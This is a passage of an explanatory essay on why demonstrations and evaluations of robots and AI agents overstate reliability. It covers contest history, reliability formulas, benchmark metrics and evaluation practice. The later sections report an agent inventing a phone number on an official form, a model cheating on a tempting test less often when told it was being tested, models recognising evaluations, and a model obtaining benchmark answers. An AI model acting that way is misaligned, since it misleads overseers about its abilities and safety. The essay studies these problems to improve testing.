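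DOT&E, the office that collects this evidence, has recently become much smaller. The Secretary of Defense ordered cuts in May 2025. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that the office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 that month to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

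The Pentagon also plans to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). This could improve testing if it brings in typical users earlier, as the National Research Council recommended, but it would make testing worse if it removed the one stage that reliably includes them.

### How often field robots broke down

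Few of the weapons in those figures were autonomous. The best early measurements for ground robots are in Carlson's 2004 thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, which examined 44 failures from 13 studies of search-and-rescue and military robots. The robots averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on what counted as a failure.

| Average time between failures | Chance of completing a one-hour demonstration | Chance of completing an eight-hour shift |
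|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 85% | 26% |
| 20 hours | 95% | 67% |

These chances assume a constant failure rate. Either kind of robot would usually look dependable in a contest, but it would fail on a third or three-quarters of its working days, depending only on the definition used.

Carlson also found that designers had often built and tested the robots' bodies and tools for a narrow range of conditions, and that radio links were too weak in cities. In two of the studies, people could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field. In another, 94% stopped the robot's task until someone finished the repair.

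Much of this evidence comes from trials. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on ten studies, eight of which were field tests. Of the other two, one covered a real emergency, the search of the World Trade Center site, and one covered two years of regular use of 13 robots. The data is also more than twenty years old, and hardware has improved since then, but better robots also get harder jobs. In the 2021 Subterranean Challenge, CSIRO's ground robots averaged only about 50 minutes between failures.

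*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel of specialists who said that changes in lighting, sensor placement, maintenance or users' behaviour can expose weaknesses that a controlled demonstration did not. The panel wanted companies to treat readiness for deployment as a separate milestone from a working prototype. These are expert opinions rather than measurements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for grasping space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation but failed some of them in tests on physical hardware.

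### Brooks on performance and competence

Test conditions explain why spectators did not see certain failures, but not why they assumed those failures would not happen. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that when a machine does something difficult, people wrongly assume it also has the many related abilities that a person who could do the same thing would usually have. By then, chess programs on laptops outranked every human player, but they could not explain to a student why one move was better than another.

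Stanley could drive 132 miles of desert track but could not drive through a town, a limit that belongs in the table's column on operating conditions. A person who can do the first can almost certainly do the second, and the public mistakenly expected the same of Stanley. Experts made this mistake too, as when DARPA called the 2005 route representative of military resupply missions.

The explanation is incomplete because people also underestimated machines, as they did after the falls of 2015 and the AI Cyber Challenge. Brooks made this kind of error too when he wrote in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that language models "cannot reason at all". A general-purpose language model has since found unknown flaws in every major operating system, which is very hard to reconcile with his claim.

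Another of Brooks's laws is that most successful AI systems have a person in the loop. The cases support this, from the operators in the garage in 2015 to Waymo's remote staff. Brooks wrote that remote workers helped San Francisco's driverless cars "every couple of minutes". Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance only once every 206 miles in the third quarter of 2026. Either the cars now need much less help, or Brooks was counting help that did not require a stop, or the other company in the city needed far more help than Waymo.

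In his remaining law, which concerns rare events, Brooks expects a long series of special cases to take decades to find and fix unless developers carefully restrict where a system operates. Waymo restricted its cars to service areas, and they reached the public long before any car meant to drive everywhere.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, offers a different explanation, based on the work that remains after a demonstration. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system that works 90% of the time has only its first "nine". Reaching 99% takes a second nine and 99.9% a third, and he said "every single nine is the same amount of work".

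If W is the work needed for one nine, then the failure rate α after a further amount of work E is

α = α₀ × 10^(−E/W)

where α₀ is the failure rate at the demonstration. Going from 90% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 99.9% to 99.999%, even though a spectator would hardly notice the second improvement. Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early version of Waymo's car in about 2014 and thought the product was very close. The public could not hail one without a driver until 2020.

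Nobody has published how much work each tenfold improvement in reliability took, so the cases allow only a rough test, based on estimates of how long each one took.

| System and period | Improvement | Time for each tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley, December 2004 to July 2005 | 20-fold, in distance between catastrophic failures | About 5 months |
| Tesla, 2017 to 2022, by Karpathy's recollection | Two or three nines | 20 to 30 months |
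| Urban Challenge robots in 2007 to Waymo's cars in 2026 | 800- to 1,000-fold, in distance between collisions | More than 6 years |
| AI agents, December 2024 to February 2026 | 18-fold, in length of software task | About 11 months |

The figure for 2007 is very uncertain. It comes from two collisions between robots in roughly 330 to 420 miles of driving, and officials prevented others. The figure for agents assumes a constant failure rate during a task, which is disputed. The rows also measure different things.

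Even so, the times differ too much for each nine to take a fixed number of years. Cars also took longer per nine in the later period, even though companies with large fleets had by then replaced university teams. This suggests that the later nines took more work, contrary to Karpathy's claim, but it does not refute him because the task had also changed, from driving on an empty desert track to driving in a city.

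Another reason to doubt that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is that rarer faults take more testing to find. A fault that causes one failure every 10,000 miles takes ten times as much driving to encounter as one that causes a failure every 1,000 miles. By the rule of three, establishing a 99% success rate at the 95% confidence level takes 300 runs without a failure, and establishing 99.9% takes 3,000. Formal models relate reliability to the amount of testing, but the National Research Council warns that they often rely on unvalidated assumptions about how quickly testing uncovers faults. For each nine to cost the same, testing would have to become about ten times cheaper each time. A company can sometimes manage this by putting its product into service. Waymo's driverless cars now cover more than 4 million miles a week, and passengers pay for some of that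 driving.

Karpathy's broader point, that adding nines of reliability takes longest where failures do serious damage, fits the cases better. Progress was quick where something else could catch a machine's mistakes, such as the proof that confirms a security flaw or the safety pilot in the X-62A. Driverless taxis and unsupervised software repair needed many more nines. Cost and law also slowed some of these technologies, so the reliability required only partly explains the pace of progress.

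Patel objected that the history of driverless cars might not apply to today's AI. Developers of those cars spent years on basic perception and common sense, which newer models already have to some degree. Moving such a model into a new kind of work might then be more like taking a driverless car to a new city than building one. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because the models still made mistakes and had many gaps. The fast improvement in the length of tasks that agents can complete supports Patel's view, but Epoch AI found in November 2026 that no model met its standard for an employee on any task, which supports Karpathy's doubts.

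### What the contests did well

None of this means the contests failed. DARPA did not claim to certify products, and several of its officials were careful in describing what the events had shown, although calling the desert route representative was an exception.

The contests also identified methods and people that later succeeded, such as the detailed maps and the race veterans behind Google's self-driving project. Shield AI, which bought Heron, later supplied software for the real F-16. An investor who backed the strongest contestants and ignored the timelines implied by the contests might have done well. We can't know how many of these people would have succeeded without a contest, since Google hired them partly from the pool that the races had created.

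A contest can also expose failures that an easier test would miss, as the collision between Talos and Skynet showed. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse contest, run by the US standards agency, in which researchers checked whether an overhead robot kept a safe distance from a human worker. The contestants still competed on productivity, so a contest can be exciting and also provide a useful safety measurement.

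The choice of events is a more serious weakness of the comparison. All nine are famous, and DARPA organised seven of them. A dull trial that led to a dependable product would probably have been too obscure to include, as would a demonstration of something soon forgotten. Surprising successes are also more likely to become famous, and they are the most likely to owe something to luck. The nine events therefore cannot show how often demonstrations in general mislead people.

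This problem affects the military data less. In 2016 DOT&E counted every operational test it reported on that year, including the 25 that found no significant problems. But its figures omit programmes that the Pentagon cancelled before operational testing, and those were probably worse than average.

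## How to read a demonstration or evaluation of an AI agent

Many of the conditions that hid failures in DARPA's contests are also common in tests of AI agents. Readers usually can't repeat the agent tests, but they can check whether a published result answers six questions.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| How many runs were there? | The number of attempts at each task, including failed ones |
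| Who chose the tasks? | Whether the developer could pick them after seeing how the agent did |
| What help did the agent get? | Hints, special tools, retries and every human intervention |
| What counted as a failure? | Whether an agent that finished the task but broke a rule still scored a success |
| How costly was the worst failure? | The most serious single outcome, not only the average |
| What would live use add? | Real users, changing software and people who don't cooperate |

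A result can show that a task is possible even if most of these questions are unanswered, but predicting how a system will perform in everyday use requires answers to nearly all of them.

### Any success and every success

By the rule of three, fifty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. At 6%, a business that used the agent 1,000 times a day would see about 60 failures daily.

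A single filmed success is much weaker evidence. An agent that works only 5% of the time would still succeed on its first attempt one time in 20, so one success is evidence only against success rates below 5%. If the company filmed several attempts and picked the best, the evidence is weaker still.

Evaluators who run each task several times have two ways to report the result. They can count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k, or only if every attempt succeeds, which is called pass^k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

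P(any success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(every success) = p^k

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
| 99% | Practically 100% | 92% |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore looks perfect on one measure and poor on the other. Which one matters depends on the use. If a programmer can easily tell which of eight attempts worked, "any success" is a fair measure. If the agent issues refunds to eight customers, the business needs all eight to be right because each attempt is final.

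A 90% average can also describe two different kinds of agent. One has a 90% chance of succeeding on every task. The other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so its average and its pass^k are both 90%, however many attempts it gets. Its users can learn which tasks to keep for themselves, while users of the first agent can't tell when it will fail. Nguyen and Fithian's repeated runs suggest that real agents fall somewhere in between, so multiplying an agent's average score by itself will usually underestimate its pass^k.

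### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure these differences systematically, using four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided into twelve measures. Consistency means repeated runs give the same outcome by similar steps and at a similar cost. Robustness means the agent still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm that does.

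The measure of consistent outcomes starts with the share of runs, p̂, in which the agent succeeds at a task:

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

The result is 1 if every run of a task ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. With enough runs, the agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would average 0.64 across tasks, and the agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks would average 1. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, because the formula measures only repeatability.

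For safety, a language model looks for broken rules and grades each as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1) severity. Then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where Rabanser and colleagues publish their results, gives one agent a safety score of 0.97 out of 1, even though the agent broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about 0.53. The formula counts four low-severity violations the same as one high-severity violation, and it has no grade above "high" for a ruinous mistake. The team leaves safety out of its overall reliability score so that good results on other measures cannot hide rare disasters.

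Predictability enters the overall score through the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If c is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

predictability = 1 − the average of (c − y)²

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

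Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months, while reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some could still fail when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The tracker's figures allow a closer look at that finding.

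| | Least accurate of the 15 agents | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Accuracy is almost five times as high in the second column, but reliability could not have risen fivefold from 0.69 on a scale that ends at 1. A fairer measure is the share of the weaker agent's shortfall from a perfect score that the better agent eliminates. That share is 76% for accuracy and about half for reliability, so reliability lags by less than it appears to from the raw figures.

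Most of the gain in reliability comes from predictability, which partly depends on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it can raise that score just by solving more tasks. Robustness had little room to rise. Consistency is less closely tied to accuracy than predictability is, and it barely differs between the two agents, so the case that reliability has lagged is stronger for consistency than for the overall score.

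The study has other limits, most of which the team acknowledges. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team used only one test setup for each. The team also minimized variation in the models' answers where it could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these scores suggest.

The published version also fixes two problems in the team's earlier work. An earlier formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results across its five runs, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. On GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a file stored alongside the task or in online copies of the benchmark.

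The newest models Princeton tested are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton reports that these models, like the older ones, improved greatly in accuracy but little in reliability. It had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the results predate the GPT-6 models and Claude Fable 5.2, so they cannot show whether the pattern still holds for the strongest agents.

### One app, five interventions

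A benchmark score can be too high because developers can train a model on very similar tasks, or too low because an agent gets stuck on an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends supplementing benchmarks with a few long tasks in real settings, and reading the agent's logs closely.

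In their own trial, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app, wrote a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple's approval took another ten days.

People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four interventions to Apple's rules or to a software crash outside the agent's control, and the fifth to the agent, which had lost track of its login details. They acknowledge that classifying the crash this way was a judgement call. Because they describe every intervention, readers can decide for themselves how many to attribute to the agent.

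The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one, which was visible in the logs but not in the successful result. Kapoor and colleagues think their instructions may have encouraged this, because they had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. The finished app also had a sound switch that did nothing. Whether the trial was a clean success depends on what counts as a failure. Apple's reviewers approved the app, but an employer might well object to an employee who invented contact details on an official form.

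Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one success cannot show how often the agent would get an app published. They spent $1,000 on the trial, so repeating it 300 times, enough to support a success rate of 99% if every run succeeded, would cost about $300,000. Nearly all of the $1,000 went on checking whether Apple had replied. Building and submitting the app cost $25, so repeating only that part 300 times would cost $7,500. But live trials are also hard to repeat partly because other people have to take part, and here Apple's staff would have to review 300 unwanted apps.

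Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed earlier trials of this kind. Almost every published one lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, and an account of both cost and performance.

It is sometimes unclear which model did the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some tests of Claude Fable 5 triggered its safeguards. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered any prompt that the safeguards flagged, and one of the apps recorded the switch only in a separate log. Evaluators who connected to the model directly got a refusal instead, and could either score it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8. A published score for "Fable 5" could therefore reflect Fable 5 alone, including some refusals, or a mix of answers from both models.

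### The failure that a short test misses

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An average result is therefore not very informative unless the test is long enough to include the rare catastrophic failures.

Suppose an agent makes a $10 mistake in 5% of its runs and a $100,000 mistake in one run out of 1,000. The small mistakes cost an average of 50 cents per run, and the large ones $100. A test of 50 runs would miss the large mistake 95% of the time. When it did, the measured average cost would be around 50 cents per run, while the true average is about 200 times as high.

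Running more tests helps, but no realistic number is likely to reveal a disaster that happens once in a million runs. Limiting what the agent can do is more practical. If an agent needs approval to issue a refund above $100, evaluators need to test whether that limit works rather than estimate how often the agent would wrongly refund $100,000. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording both the forbidden actions an agent attempts and how many of them the controls block. It also calls for setting a minimum acceptable result on each measure before the runs begin, which prevents a company from lowering the standard after seeing the results. It rejects a single combined score, which would let strengths elsewhere offset a serious weakness.

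### Where robots are a poor guide

The history of robots can make software look less useful than it is. A humanoid that falls over may need repair, but an AI agent that writes a faulty program can discard it and try again for very little money, as long as someone or something can recognise the fault.

The quality of that check largely determines how much retrying helps. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, the chance that the accepted answer is wrong is

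(1 − p)f ÷ [p + (1 − p)f]

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and an agent keeps trying until one of its answers is accepted. An agent that is right half the time will end up with a wrong answer about 9% of the time, and one that is right 5% of the time will end up with a wrong answer 66% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. Princeton University's research page *SAgE* lists a paper on this limit.

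Kirgis (2025), in *hal lightning talk*, reports that in a set of runs the Princeton group analysed, agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a possible solution. This difference may overstate the benefit of checking, because tasks with easily checked answers may also be easier to solve.

Mathematics is the best case. A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so f is practically zero. A system that finds a valid proof only once in 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000. Once it finds one, the failed attempts don't matter to the people who use the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they wanted to prove. Driverless cars have no equivalent, because passengers need their next journey to go well and can't reuse an earlier success.

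An imperfect agent can also be useful if a person checks its work. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking the agent's attempt takes ten minutes, and the agent is right 90% of the time. A person who checks every attempt and redoes the failures spends an average of 16 minutes per task. If checking takes 55 minutes, the average is 61 minutes and the agent wastes time. These averages hold only if the person catches every mistake, and Uber's fatal crash in 2018 showed that people don't always do so. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a good assistant but is unacceptable on its own.

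Developers can also repair a fault in every copy of an agent at once. That makes progress faster than it usually is with hardware, but it weakens the evidence from earlier runs.

Poor test setups can make software look much worse than it is. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that the model scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers, with one set of tools and 33% with another. The researchers later ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, and corrected some grading errors by hand. Princeton University's *HAL* explains that the score rose so much that they declared the benchmark solved. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody has yet found the right tools.

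The comparison with robots becomes more useful again once an agent can act on the outside world, because it can't take back an email the way it can keep rewriting a program. Kapoor and colleagues mention an experiment in which agents attempted to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

### Models that recognise a test

Being in a contest did not make DARPA's robots drive more carefully, but a language model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. Recent models are good at telling tests from ordinary use.

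*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, guessing would rank them correctly 50% of the time. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families did best. The researchers asked the models directly, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. They also don't measure whether recognizing an evaluation changes what a model does.

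In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models do.

Models may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions is not enough to measure recognition. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect, and found internal signals in all six that helped separate test prompts from real ones. But at least 94% of each model's answers on an honesty test contained no sign that the model had recognised the test. They also describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

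The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the most dramatic result, from a quick experiment it calls "very tentative". Claude Fable 5.2 cheated by taking a shortcut in 34% of runs of a test designed to tempt models into cheating. This fell to 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used a single, rather artificial environment, but the result suggests that some models now behave better when told they are being tested.

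In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite gap. All six models they tested succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in similar decisions in real use. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

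These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the models and tests differed. Together they suggest that a safety test can make an agent look better or worse than it will be in use, so readers can't just lower every score by a fixed amount.

Anthropic's investigators judged that recognizing a test had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company did not estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to discount the audit's results.

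Whether an agent recognises that it is being tested matters less when the test measures ability. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, because an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knows about the test. That reasoning fails if the agent can get the test's answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark and obtained its answers, which shows considerable skill but not the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

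### Tests closer to use

Developers can avoid some of these problems by measuring agents in real work. OpenAI has begun comparing evaluations with similar decisions in actual use to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found. This shows whether a test predicts behaviour, which artificial tests alone cannot do. For this to work, the company needs enough comparable cases and must judge both by the same standard.

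A trial deployment can also test the people and rules around an agent. Chatrath and colleagues use one batch of cases to choose the cheapest rule for sending an agent's answers to a human reviewer. They then freeze the rule and test it on new cases, so that it can't pass merely because they fitted it to the first batch. If reviewers see only finished answers, the team can compare rules on saved runs. If people can step in during a run, their help changes what the agent does next, so saved runs are not enough.

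In a staged release, a company starts with a few users or low-risk tasks and expands if the results are good. Waymo expanded its service areas this way, and Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The size of each step matters. If an agent handles 300 real cases without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If the next stage has 3,000 cases, the company should be prepared for as many as 30 failures, or perhaps slightly more with bad luck. That may be acceptable for misfiled documents but not for wrong medical advice.

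Incident reports cover failures that nobody thought to test for. A single unexpected incident can be strong evidence that earlier tests missed something, so it can change a risk assessment even when nobody knows how common the failure is. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

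Companies still decide most of what outsiders see, but in late 2026 two of them began letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

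Evaluators with this kind of access may be able to see failed runs, discarded tests and incidents that companies leave out of launch announcements. How much the public learns will depend on what the evaluators may examine under their agreements, and on whether they disclose in their reports what the company removed.
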